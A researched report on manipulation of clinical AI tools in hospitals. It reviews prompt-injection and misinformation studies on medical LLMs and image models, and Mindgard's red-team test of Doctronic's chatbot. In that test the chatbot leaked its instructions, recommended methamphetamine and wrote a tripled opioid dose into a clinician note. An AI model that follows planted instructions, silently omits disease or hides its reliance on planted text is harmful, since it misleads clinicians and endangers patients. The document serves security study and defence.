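# Securing clinical AI tools against manipulation in hospital networks

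## Where clinical AI sits in a hospital network

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a trained model to inform or carry out part of patient care. Some tools mark suspicious areas on scans, others estimate which inpatients are likely to get worse, and a growing number draft notes or summarise records. Many newer tools use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text, and often to images. Regulators have approved only a small proportion of such systems as medical devices, according to *Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), a summary by the German research centre EKFZ for Digital Health of its review in *Nature*.

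Hospitals connect clinical AI tools to the systems that hold patient information. The centre of the network is the electronic health record (EHR), which stores notes, letters, prescriptions and results. An image archive stores scans, laboratory systems send results to the EHR, and bedside equipment often shares the same network. The vendor, which sells the AI tool, links it to one or more of these systems. Many AI tools do not run on the hospital's own computers, and the underlying model may belong to another company, the model developer. An outsider who can change what a tool reads, or the data its model learned from, may therefore be able to change what a doctor sees without breaking into the hospital's systems.

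### The kinds of tool

Image readers and risk scores are the older kinds of clinical AI. Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, spread only recently, as did record summarisers and patient chatbots. The newest are agents, which can take actions in other systems, such as changing a record or sending a message.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) has the best independent count of their use. It is based on answers from 2,203 US hospitals to a survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and October 2025. The last column below gives its figures.

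| Kind of tool | Reads from | Writes to | US hospitals using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image reader | Scanner or image archive | Marks on the image, or a priority flag in the radiologist's list | 55% |
| Risk score | Vital signs, test results and diagnoses in the EHR | A score or alert in the EHR | 70% (for inpatients) |
| Ambient scribe | Sound of the consultation, sometimes the earlier record | A draft note in the EHR, which a clinician signs | 73% |
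| Record summariser | Notes, letters and results in the EHR | A summary on screen, a handover document or a discharge summary | 26–34%, depending on the document |
| Patient chatbot | The patient's messages, the hospital's reference pages, sometimes the record | A reply to the patient, sometimes a booking | 32% |
| Agent | Whatever its account can open | Record entries, orders, messages | Not asked |

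Some products fit more than one row of the table. In September 2026 Oracle Health, a large EHR vendor, released an agent for hospital nurses that searches the record by voice, summarises it and makes entries in it (Pennic, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*, 2026). The column on writing matters most for security. Misleading a summariser gives one doctor one bad summary, but misleading an agent with write access can put an error into the record that all the other staff and tools rely on. According to a paraphrase by Imprivata (2026), which sells access-control software, the US health sector's coordinating council has compared an agent with excessive EHR permissions to a compromised insider.

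### How many hospitals use them

In the 2025 hospital survey, 81% of hospitals used AI. Predictive AI, which produces a score or forecast, was used by 69%, and generative AI, which produces new text or other content, by 77%, up from 32% a year earlier. About 55% of the hospitals replied. Richwine and colleagues weighted the answers for size, ownership and region, but weighting cannot correct for hospitals keener on AI being more likely to reply. A smaller market-research survey of 120 US health systems found that 75% used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026).

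Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from a third-party developer and 61% had tools from their EHR developer, so many had both. A hospital may therefore have software from several companies reading the same chart, each through its own connection that needs to be secured.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 72% of physicians said they used at least one AI tool, and 28% used AI to summarise charts. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. By November, Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, was reporting a newer survey in which AI use had risen sharply over the year and many physicians used it for clinical decisions.

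There is no reliable figure for how many health organisations use AI agents. The most quoted figure comes from a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, which sells software for controlling AI agents. In that survey, described in *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. KLAS Research, which studies the health technology market, found only one organisation using agents among those it interviewed for a late-2025 report (HIT Consultant, 2025). *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, by the consultants McHugh and Higley (2026), gives a figure of 3% of health systems. The figures' different dates explain some of the gap, and different definitions of an agent probably explain more. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) found early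 deployments concentrated in administrative work, and an agent that chases insurance approvals may well count in one survey and not in another. The American Hospital Association's questionnaire had no item on agents, so it can't resolve the difference. For agents that are involved in patient care, 28% looks like a generous upper estimate.

### Tools the hospital has not approved

Staff also use AI that their hospital never chose. In the Imprivata survey, 72% of leaders said that people in their industry or organisation were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. Pennic's *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (2026) misstates this figure in its headline as a share of organisations rather than of leaders surveyed.

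Independent evidence is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) surveyed all 70 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who cared for general inpatients at one large US teaching hospital, which had not endorsed any AI tool for this work. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in clinical work, most of them for under a quarter of their cases. Most used OpenEvidence, a free service that answers medical questions from published literature, and only four named ChatGPT. The sample was small and came from one hospital, and using a tool that a hospital has not endorsed is less serious than using one it has forbidden. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a publisher that sells its own clinical reference product, reported a broader survey of 518 clinicians and administrators, in which 40% had come across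 unauthorised AI tools at work and nearly 20% admitted using them.

Doctors turn to general chatbots mostly for practical reasons. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) analysed what Swedish doctors wrote about using them in the winter of 2023–24. The doctors usually used ChatGPT on personal accounts, for second opinions, rare cases and paperwork, and described making up for gaps in the hospital's own systems.

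Patient data leaks this way even without an attacker. In 2024 an automated meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. In the United States, the hospital group Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after an employee put patient data into an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, 2026). An unapproved tool also leaves a gap in the hospital's defences against manipulation, because the security team cannot filter its inputs or log its outputs.

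### One referral letter, from outside to a decision

Suppose a family doctor refers a man with weight loss and anaemia to a hospital's bowel clinic. The hospital uses an LLM to summarise records before appointments. The letter goes through these stages:

1. The family doctor writes it. The letter may contain the patient's own account, text pasted from another clinic's report, and sentences that the practice's own AI scribe drafted. The patient, the other clinic, the scribe's vendor and anyone who has broken into the practice's accounts can all influence the words.
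2. The letter travels by fax, email or an electronic exchange between organisations, or the patient uploads it. Someone with access to that channel can alter the letter, add a page or send a forged one.
3. A clerk or a piece of import software files it in the EHR. This step normally checks that the letter belongs to the right patient. It does not check whether the letter contains sentences aimed at a machine. From here on the letter has the same standing as the rest of the chart.
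4. The summariser collects the letter, earlier notes and recent results and passes them to the model with the vendor's standing instructions. Some tools also use retrieval, which means looking up documents, such as treatment guidelines, and giving them to the model with the question. Whoever can edit those documents then has influence too. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* singles out compromised plug-ins and retrieval systems as a particular worry, because the user has no sign that anything has changed.
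5. The specialist reads the summary, perhaps without opening the letter, and decides whether the man needs an urgent colonoscopy or a routine one. No outsider acts at this stage, but this is where the earlier influence reaches the patient. If the specialist copies the summary into a note, the next tool will read it as the hospital's own writing.

Researchers have shown that instructions planted in web pages and emails can take over LLM applications that read them. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, argue that instructions in imported clinical notes and outside documents could do the same to a tool connected to the EHR.

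### Why the model cannot keep instructions apart from data

Older software can usually separate commands from data. When a carefully written hospital program looks up a surname in a database, it sends the command and the surname separately, so the database never runs the surname as a command, whatever characters it contains.

A clinical tool built on an LLM joins the vendor's instructions, the doctor's request and the patient's documents into one sequence and splits it into short pieces called tokens. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate which token is likely to come next, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. This training makes a model less likely to follow an instruction in a patient's document, but no separate mechanism stops that text from influencing the output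 as an instruction from the vendor or doctor would.

Medical writing makes the problem harder because referral letters are full of legitimate instructions, such as to repeat a blood test in two weeks or stop a tablet before a scan. A summary that left these out would be dangerous, so a hospital cannot strip every command from incoming text. The model has to pass on instructions meant for the doctor and ignore any meant for itself, though both are written as ordinary sentences.

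Prompt injection is text or image content that a model treats as instructions when it should be treated only as data. It is indirect when the content arrives in material the model reads, such as a letter or web page, rather than from the person using the tool.

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data that a developer uses to train or adjust a model, or that the model uses for reference. It can make the model's answers wrong across a whole subject or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

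Poisoning and prompt injection can both reach a model through the same retrieved document. A false dosage in a guideline is poisoning, while a sentence in that guideline telling the model to ignore the patient's allergies is prompt injection. Conventional risk scores and many image readers take in only numbers or pixels and follow no written instructions, so prompt injection does not apply to them. They can still be attacked through poisoning and adversarial inputs, which are small, deliberate changes to an image or other input that push a model towards the wrong answer.

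### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists group harms by which of three properties of a system they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that the information is correct and nobody has altered it without authority. Availability means that people can use the system when they need it.

Manipulating a clinical AI tool is chiefly an attack on integrity, whereas ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, is chiefly an attack on availability. Staff notice ransomware quickly because their screens stop working, and the hospital goes into downtime, working on paper or from backups. A manipulated AI tool keeps running, so no outage alerts the doctor when a summary arrives on time and in the usual format with one diagnosis missing or one dose changed. Recovery is also different,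 because restoring a backup does not show which patients' care was based on a bad summary.

Attacks on clinical AI can have some of the same effects as other attacks on hospital networks. Ransomware gangs often steal data as well as locking it. Goh and colleagues describe how prompt injection can extract private records, and how floods of computationally demanding requests can make an AI service too slow to use. Still, the distinctive danger of clinical AI tools is that they can produce wrong content that looks right. In experiments, hidden instructions have made a model miss a plainly visible tumour in a tissue sample, according to the summary from EKFZ for Digital Health.

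### Who might do it

Intrusions into hospital systems in general, by criminals and others, are well documented. UMC Health System's *Cerner Incident Substitute Notice* (2026) describes a case in which an unauthorised party had access to older systems belonging to the record vendor Cerner by January 2025, but Cerner informed the hospital only that October. The intruder did not access the hospital's own computers. States have also done harm. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, the malicious program that disrupted English hospitals in 2017.

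There is also some evidence of commercial misuse of records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic flags improper access to Michigan Medicine patient records* reports that Michigan Medicine, a US academic hospital group, notified about 551 patients that outside companies might have obtained their records through a national exchange without proper authorisation. A company that wanted an AI tool to favour its drug would have a motive to go further, and a patient might slant a letter to obtain a particular prescription, but both scenarios remain supposition. Insiders have exposed data, though the known cases involving AI look like carelessness. Loma Linda University Health (2026), for instance, reported that someone had mistakenly uploaded a patient file to an outside AI platform during an approved study.

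None of these cases involves anyone manipulating a clinical AI tool. Goh and colleagues describe models that researchers manipulated in experiments, and the experts Bettelheim cites describe an outsider hijacking a hospital agent as a possibility. The lack of a known case is only weakly reassuring, because a hospital that acted on a manipulated summary would probably record the result as an ordinary clinical mistake.

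## How instructions hidden in clinical data change a model's answer

An LLM processes its instructions and a patient's documents as one sequence, so text planted in a document can shift the probabilities of what it writes next enough to change the answer. The effect can outlast a single reply because a chatbot normally processes the whole conversation again at each turn, including the planted text and the unsafe answer it produced.

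Forms of prompt injection differ in who writes the text and where it sits. In direct injection, the person using the tool types it. Goh and colleagues describe a user who gets a poorly secured hospital tool to list every patient with a particular diagnosis. They distinguish this from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get round a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction. In indirect injection, the doctor or patient using the tool normally doesn't know the text is there. Both direct and indirect injections can be placed in images, since many models now read words in pictures. In some experiments, an honest user types an ordinary message and software alters it on its way to the model.

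### Unsafe advice in simulated consultations

The most cited medical experiment altered honest messages in this way. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, which appeared in JAMA Network Open in December 2025, used scripted conversations between simulated patients and three small commercial models. Five doctors graded its 12 scenarios by how much harm the unsafe advice could do. The planted text promoted red ginseng for diabetes at the lower end of the scale and, at the upper end, the opioid oxycodone for a tension headache or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

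Each conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, the patient asked for treatment, the model made a recommendation, the patient asked about safety, and the model gave follow-up advice. Software added the planted text to the patient's message at turn 3. The researchers ran each scenario on each model three times with planted text and three times without, for 108 conversations of each kind.

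| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three, with planted text | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without planted text, the models gave unsafe advice at turn 4 in 4 of 108 conversations (3.7%). The gap is wide enough that the small numbers hardly affect the main result. The turn-6 figure is striking because the patient had just asked whether the treatment was safe, which gave the model a chance to correct itself. But the attack doesn't account for all of that figure. In the opioid scenarios, the models repeated mildly inappropriate advice at turn 6 in 10 of 36 conversations without an attack, compared with 18 of 36 with one.

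The article's breakdown by severity contains an error. Its table lists five scenarios of extremely high harm and four of high harm, which makes 45 and 36 attacked conversations at nine per scenario. The text, however, reports 33 successes out of 36 for extremely high harm and 42 out of 45 for high harm, so the researchers seem to have swapped the labels. The six failed attacks, all on Claude 3 Haiku, fit that explanation, since three involved thalidomide (extremely high harm) and three involved opioids for coughs and flu (high harm). The correct figures would then be 42 of 45 (93.3%) for extremely high harm and 33 of 36 (91.7%) for high harm. The article's text has no correction notice, and later papers have copied the 91.7%. The control figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the breakdown by type of scenario shows one unsafe reply at turn 4 but the total shows four. Neither error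 affects the conclusion.

In October 2025 the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario on three of the strongest models of the time. This time the software sat in the patient's web browser and altered the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in five runs out of five, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four out of five. No model recommended it in the 15 runs without planted text. In the one failed attack, the planted text influenced the conversation at first, but the model then corrected itself. Five runs per model is a very small sample, and five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about one in two.

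The set-up also assumes a powerful attacker, who can rewrite a patient's message inside the browser. Such an attacker could probably rewrite the reply on the screen too, and deceive the patient directly. The experiment therefore shows that these models would act on planted medical evidence, but not how often an attacker would find this the easiest route. The researchers did not test text arriving in a letter or a retrieved document. They used scripts in place of real patients, no clinician checked the model's replies before they reached the patient, and newer models have since replaced all six that they tested.

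### Instructions inside images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four general-purpose models that read both images and text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed, clearly visible cancers, three for each of six image types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images and tissue slides. They planted text in the written question, in the image itself or in the image shown just before it, to try to make the model describe a diseased organ as healthy. Across 594 attacks, all four models missed far more tumours than they did without the planted text.

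| Model | Tumours missed without planted text | Tumours missed with planted text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column shows that these 2024 models already read medical images too poorly for a hospital to rely on them for this job. The rise in the second column still matters because a few planted words caused all of it. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, words that a person would easily miss worked about as well as conspicuous ones. The two Claude models were much less affected by the inconspicuous versions. Planting the text in the previous image did less damage overall but sometimes worked, which is a concern for any tool that reads a series of scans together.

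Outsiders also have two realistic opportunities to alter a scan. Clusmann and colleagues point out that many scans come from outside radiology practices, on discs or through shared servers, and that a hospital using an outside company's model sends them out for analysis.

All 18 patients had cancer, so the study could not show whether planted text also makes models report problems that aren't there. A later study of surgical video, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), showed that it can. It tested models on 100 short clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, a polyp or a forgotten surgical sponge. When false on-screen text indicated bleeding, accuracy on ten clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3% for Qwen 2.5-VL and from 90% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. False text indicating no bleeding also lowered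 every model's accuracy on clips with real bleeding.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall across the eight tasks. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 45% when the planted text was in the written question and to 50% when the text stayed on screen for the whole clip. In the same two conditions, GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy fell from 65% to 21% and 24%. Text that appeared only briefly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by less than ten points. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict on bleeding. With planted text on the screen, the models got these intermediate observations wrong too, and their wrong verdicts followed from them.

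### Attack success and clinical harm

A model can follow planted text without endangering anyone. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing models, that measures danger separately from compliance. Of its 9,697 cases, 1,226 contain an attack. The planted text is in the user's message in 644 of these and in a document the tool has retrieved in the other 582. Lee and colleagues tested 13 openly available models on a held-out tenth of the cases, so each model faced 67 attacks in user messages and 64 in retrieved documents.

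An LLM judge graded every answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). A grade 2 answer could mislead, and a grade 3 answer could cause serious harm. Lee and colleagues counted an attack as successful at grade 2 or above and as a clinical harm event at grade 3 or above, so the difference between the two rates is the share of answers at grade 2. The attack success rate does not separately measure whether the model followed the planted text.

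The table shows four of the 13 models without any added defence. Each pair of figures gives attack success first and clinical harm second.

| Model | Direct attacks | Retrieval-borne attacks | Unreadable verdicts, direct | Unreadable verdicts, retrieval-borne |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 79.1% / 68.7% | 59.4% / 1.6% | 10 of 67 | 0 of 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% / 86.6% | 59.4% / 37.5% | 35 of 67 | 2 of 64 |
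| MedGemma 27B | 74.6% / 67.2% | 56.2% / 26.6% | 23 of 67 | 15 of 64 |
| Meditron 70B | 97.0% / 94.0% | 81.2% / 53.1% | 53 of 67 | 5 of 64 |

With direct attacks, the rates of attack success and serious harm stay close together. With retrieved documents they diverge, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of danger. Attacks succeeded 59.4% of the time against both Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but Qwen produced one seriously harmful answer and Llama produced 24. Meditron gave some of the most harmful answers when the retrieved document was bad, even though its developers had trained it further on medical text.

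Lee and colleagues attribute the divergence to the instructions in the planted text. A direct attack is usually a request for something concrete, such as a dose or a decision about an emergency, so a compliant answer is dangerous. A planted document more often changed how the model framed the evidence or which source it cited, which the judge tended to rate grade 2.

The choice of cases probably also explains part of the gap. Of the 644 direct attacks, 600 involve emergency triage, while 548 of the 582 attacks through retrieved documents involve guidelines and research evidence. MPIB therefore can't show whether a planted document would do less harm than a planted message in the same emergency. It also assumes the planted document has already reached the model, so it does not measure how often that would happen.

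The harm percentages are unreliable because the scoring software could not read the format of about 27% of the judge's verdicts, and Lee and colleagues counted each of these as harmful. Their appendices contain enough figures to reconstruct the counts in the last two columns of the table. For Llama 3.1 70B under direct attack, the judge gave 32 readable verdicts and found serious harm in 23. Counting the 35 unreadable verdicts as harmful as well gives the published 86.6% (58 of 67). Without the unreadable verdicts, the direct-attack harm rate across the 13 models ranges from 50% to 88%, which is still high.

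Changing the judge affects the results much more. When Qwen-2.5 32B graded the same answers, no model exceeded 38% on direct attacks, and when Mixtral 8x7B did, none exceeded 2%. Two doctors who graded 300 answers agreed closely with each other, but their grades were not compared with the automated judge's. Across several versions of the main judge's instructions, though, retrieved documents consistently produced a larger share of answers that were misleading but not seriously dangerous.

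### False statements that contain no instruction

Planted text can influence a model without giving it an instruction, for example by reading like a colleague's opinion. A false clinical claim in a patient's record falls between prompt injection and poisoned reference data. It may be harder to defend against than an explicit instruction, because hospital records are full of sincere claims that look just like it.

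In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested both kinds of text on medical exam questions. In one case, a planted note citing expert consensus changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medication to reassurance. They also tested whether several LLMs discussing a case would catch the false text, as a team of doctors might. Discussion helps when someone disagrees, but every model in the group had read the same false text. With Llama 3.3 70B, attacks changed 52% of correct answers to the attacker's choice when the model worked alone and 61% when it worked in a group. With the newer Qwen3.8 27B, the figures were 29% alone and 22% to 27% in groups.

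Models misled by planted text often had the knowledge to reject it. When Sakib and colleagues showed a misled model the planted text by itself and asked it to check the text against the patient's findings, the model rejected the text in 84–89% of cases.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a single false sentence on answers to 10,932 medical questions across 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Just over half of the answers that had been right became wrong, and most of those changed to the option that the false sentence supported. Claims that looked like official guidance or a discharge note overturned 69.5% of correct answers, compared with 18.5% for claims attributed to the patient. Models seem much more likely to accept a false claim when it looks like hospital paperwork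 than when it comes from the patient, which is worrying for tools that import documents from elsewhere.

Some of this drop may be reasonable behaviour, since an exam candidate who reads a new rule next to a question might apply it. When clinicians reviewed a sample of the items, they confirmed that the original answer was still correct in only 84%. A real chart also contains other evidence. When Zhou and colleagues supplied a true statement for the right option along with false ones for the others, average accuracy was almost unchanged at 70.5%, although 18.7% of previously correct answers still became wrong. Clinicians reviewed 89 misled responses for harm and found that 34 combined a wrong answer, reliance on the false claim and potential for serious harm.

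Text can mislead a model without offering false evidence. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared an invented clinical claim with a bare statement that a particular option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the planted option 21% of the time after the invented claim and 49% of the time after the bare statement.

The researchers then tested when planted text starts to affect the answer, using a smaller model whose written reasoning can be read. They used 40 cases in which the reasoning led to the planted answer without ever mentioning the planted text. They cut each piece of reasoning at several points, attached the first part to a clean copy of the question and let the model finish it 30 times. When the planted text contained invented evidence, the model became as likely as not to give the planted answer once it had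 about a third of the reasoning. When the text only stated the answer, this took about 70% of the reasoning. False evidence seems to affect the reasoning from early on, while a bare assertion seems to shift the conclusion near the end. Part of the late rise may be ordinary behaviour, because the researchers had no comparison with reasoning on untouched questions.

### What a doctor reading the answer would notice

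A doctor's review may not be a reliable safeguard against hidden instructions that make a model leave out disease. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, planted text in discharge letters and medical images that the model Gemma 3 27B then had to describe. Some of this text was meant to make the model omit disease. In one case, the model's answer to the untouched letter named a kidney cancer and the patient's other illnesses, while its answer to the altered letter was fluent and cheerful and contained no diagnosis. Two physicians rated a sample of 234 answers and flagged almost none of those with missing disease. Such omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to know what the answer should have included.

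The second kind of attack aimed to make the model recommend the blood-pressure drug nifedipine. No answer to an untouched letter or image mentioned it. With planted text in the letters, the drug appeared in 35 of 50 answers under one version of the attack and in all 50 under another. The first version was often detectable, because in 30 of the 50 answers the model cited an internal prescribing note as its reason. Under the second version, no answer contained such a clue, and the model listed nifedipine as one reasonable option among several, as in an ordinary recommendation.

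Larger models also fail to mention planted text. In a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad found that GPT-5.4's visible reply left out the bare assertion 87% of the time and the invented evidence 52% of the time. GPT-5.4 had adopted the wrong answer in 61% of the replies that left out the assertion, but in only 2% of those that left out the invented evidence. A doctor who saw only the reply could not tell whether the model had adopted the wrong answer or ignored the planted text.

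### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models are much better at ignoring planted commands. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against an automated attacker, and on the company's hardest test of direct injection the model failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, and according to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against it in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the previous Opus model. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and external content than through the chat.

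None of the medical studies tested Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, and their results for slightly older models are mixed. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues ran MPIB on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither model gave a seriously harmful answer when the planted text was in a retrieved document, which was clearly better than most of the 13 older models. But under direct attack, the judge found serious harm in 62.7% and 70.1% of cases respectively, about the same as for Qwen-2.5 72B, a 2024 model.

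Their attack success rates on retrieved documents were still 40.6% and 54.7%, even though their rates of serious harm were zero. The judge classed about 80% of both models' answers as refusals, so for GPT-5.5 at least 14 of the 64 cases must have been counted as both a refusal and a successful attack. Refusing to answer a treatment question may be unhelpful or even misleading, but it is a different kind of failure from recommending the wrong drug.

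There is less sign of progress against false statements. In MedMisBench, one false sentence overturned 36% of GPT-5.4's correct answers and 65% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, with both models set to reason at some length. Longer reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more resistant but made both Gemini models less resistant. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it raised the share of correct answers that one sentence could overturn from 37.5% to 54.0%. The company tests mostly check whether a model carries out a stranger's command. A false chart entry contains no command, and to reject it a model has to discount a document that looks as official as the rest of the record.

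## What tests of medical AI products in use have found

The medical experiments described so far tested models on their own or in simulated consultations. A product in use surrounds the model with other software, such as lists of permitted drugs, and often with staff who check its work, so an unsafe answer does not always lead to an unsafe action. In early 2026 the London security firm Mindgard published tests of two such products: Doctronic, a chatbot that patients consult about their health, and Heidi, an ambient scribe. Both companies disputed how much the unsafe text mattered, but neither denied that the testers had obtained it.

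### Utah's pilot for prescription renewals

Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs a public chatbot and employs doctors who see patients online across the United States. In December 2025 Utah began letting the company's AI handle repeat prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. A state office can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI products under supervision. The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement of 6 January, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to give an AI system a legal role in renewal decisions.

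The system checks the patient's prescription history and asks about matters such as new side effects. It then recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes injectables and drugs for pain and ADHD.

In the first phase of Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals, a physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials gave this explanation after refusing an April request from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board to suspend the pilot. The pilot was still in that phase seven months after it started, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Early coverage had suggested that no doctor was involved. *As Utah gives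 AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) opened with that claim but went on to report that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug category and a random 10% after that.

### What Mindgard got the chatbot to do

On 9 January, three days after Utah's announcement, Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, but not the system that handles renewals in Utah. In a direct prompt injection attack, described in Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, the testers typed messages that led the chatbot to disclose about sixty pages of its standing instructions and then to treat invented official announcements as genuine. It went on to say that regulators had suspended approval of COVID-19 vaccines. It also recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and gave instructions for making the drug.

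The most important result for hospitals was that testers could corrupt the structured clinical note that Doctronic's chatbot writes to brief a doctor. Patients must talk to the chatbot before a video appointment with a Doctronic doctor. The testers planted a false standard dose for OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, then posed as a patient with chronic back pain who wanted only the standard dose. The resulting note recommended 30 mg every 12 hours, three times the usual dose. This read as the tool's own recommendation, so a doctor would have seen no sign of a patient pressing for more opioids. The product also stored the note and gave it to the model in later conversations, where the false dose carried over without further manipulation.

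The test raised the recommended dose in a draft note for a fictional patient, and there was no prescription. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the first news report, wrongly described this as tripling a patient's prescribed dose.

Mindgard did not request or fill any prescription, open real patient records or interfere with a live consultation. It does not report that any doctor read or acted on the altered note. It also doesn't say how many attempts it made, so readers can't calculate a success rate like those in the laboratory studies. It claims the same approach would work with any drug, but it extrapolates this from one drug.

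### How Doctronic responded

Mindgard filed a support ticket on 23 January asking how to report the flaws. A company employee replied the same day, received a document with the details and said the company had passed it to an internal team. Two days later an automated message closed the ticket. On 27 January Mindgard wrote that the flaws remained and that it intended to publish, and on 29 January another automated message closed the ticket. Mindgard published on 3 March. The handling looks poor, but the messages show only that a support system closed the ticket. The company's engineers may have been working on the problem.

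Doctronic's public reply was that the testers had examined a different system. Its co-chief executive Matt Pavelle set out the differences in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*:

- The Utah system takes the drug from the patient's medical records and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed.
- It cannot go outside a fixed list of drugs or change a dose.
- Doctronic excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, from all its programmes.
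- Software outside the model checks doses and drug interactions against clinical databases.
- Unusual behaviour sends the case to a physician.

Pavelle also said that a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it, both in Utah's first phase and in the company's services elsewhere.

These are good reasons to doubt that Mindgard's method could have produced an opioid prescription, but they come mostly from the developer's description of its own system. Mindgard's founder told MedCity News that the firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed, and no outside tester appears to have published a test of the Utah system.

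In a status note from about three months into the pilot, included in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, state officials concluded that the pilot's safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". People trying to manipulate the tool are not typical users, and the only safeguard against them in the note is the block on controlled drugs.

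### Limits outside the model

The dispute is about where a product enforces its limits. A model processes a written rule only as more text, and Doctronic's chatbot revealed its instructions despite a written rule never to do so.

A rule in ordinary software works differently because the program never reads the conversation, so nothing typed there can change the result. Suppose a manipulated model proposes oxycodone for a patient who takes a blood-pressure tablet. Before the request reaches a pharmacy, a conventional program compares the drug with a fixed list, then compares the drug and dose with the existing prescription. Both checks fail, and the program stops the request. Pavelle made the same point when he said that a researcher might get the chatbot to say it would prescribe a drug without any prescription following.

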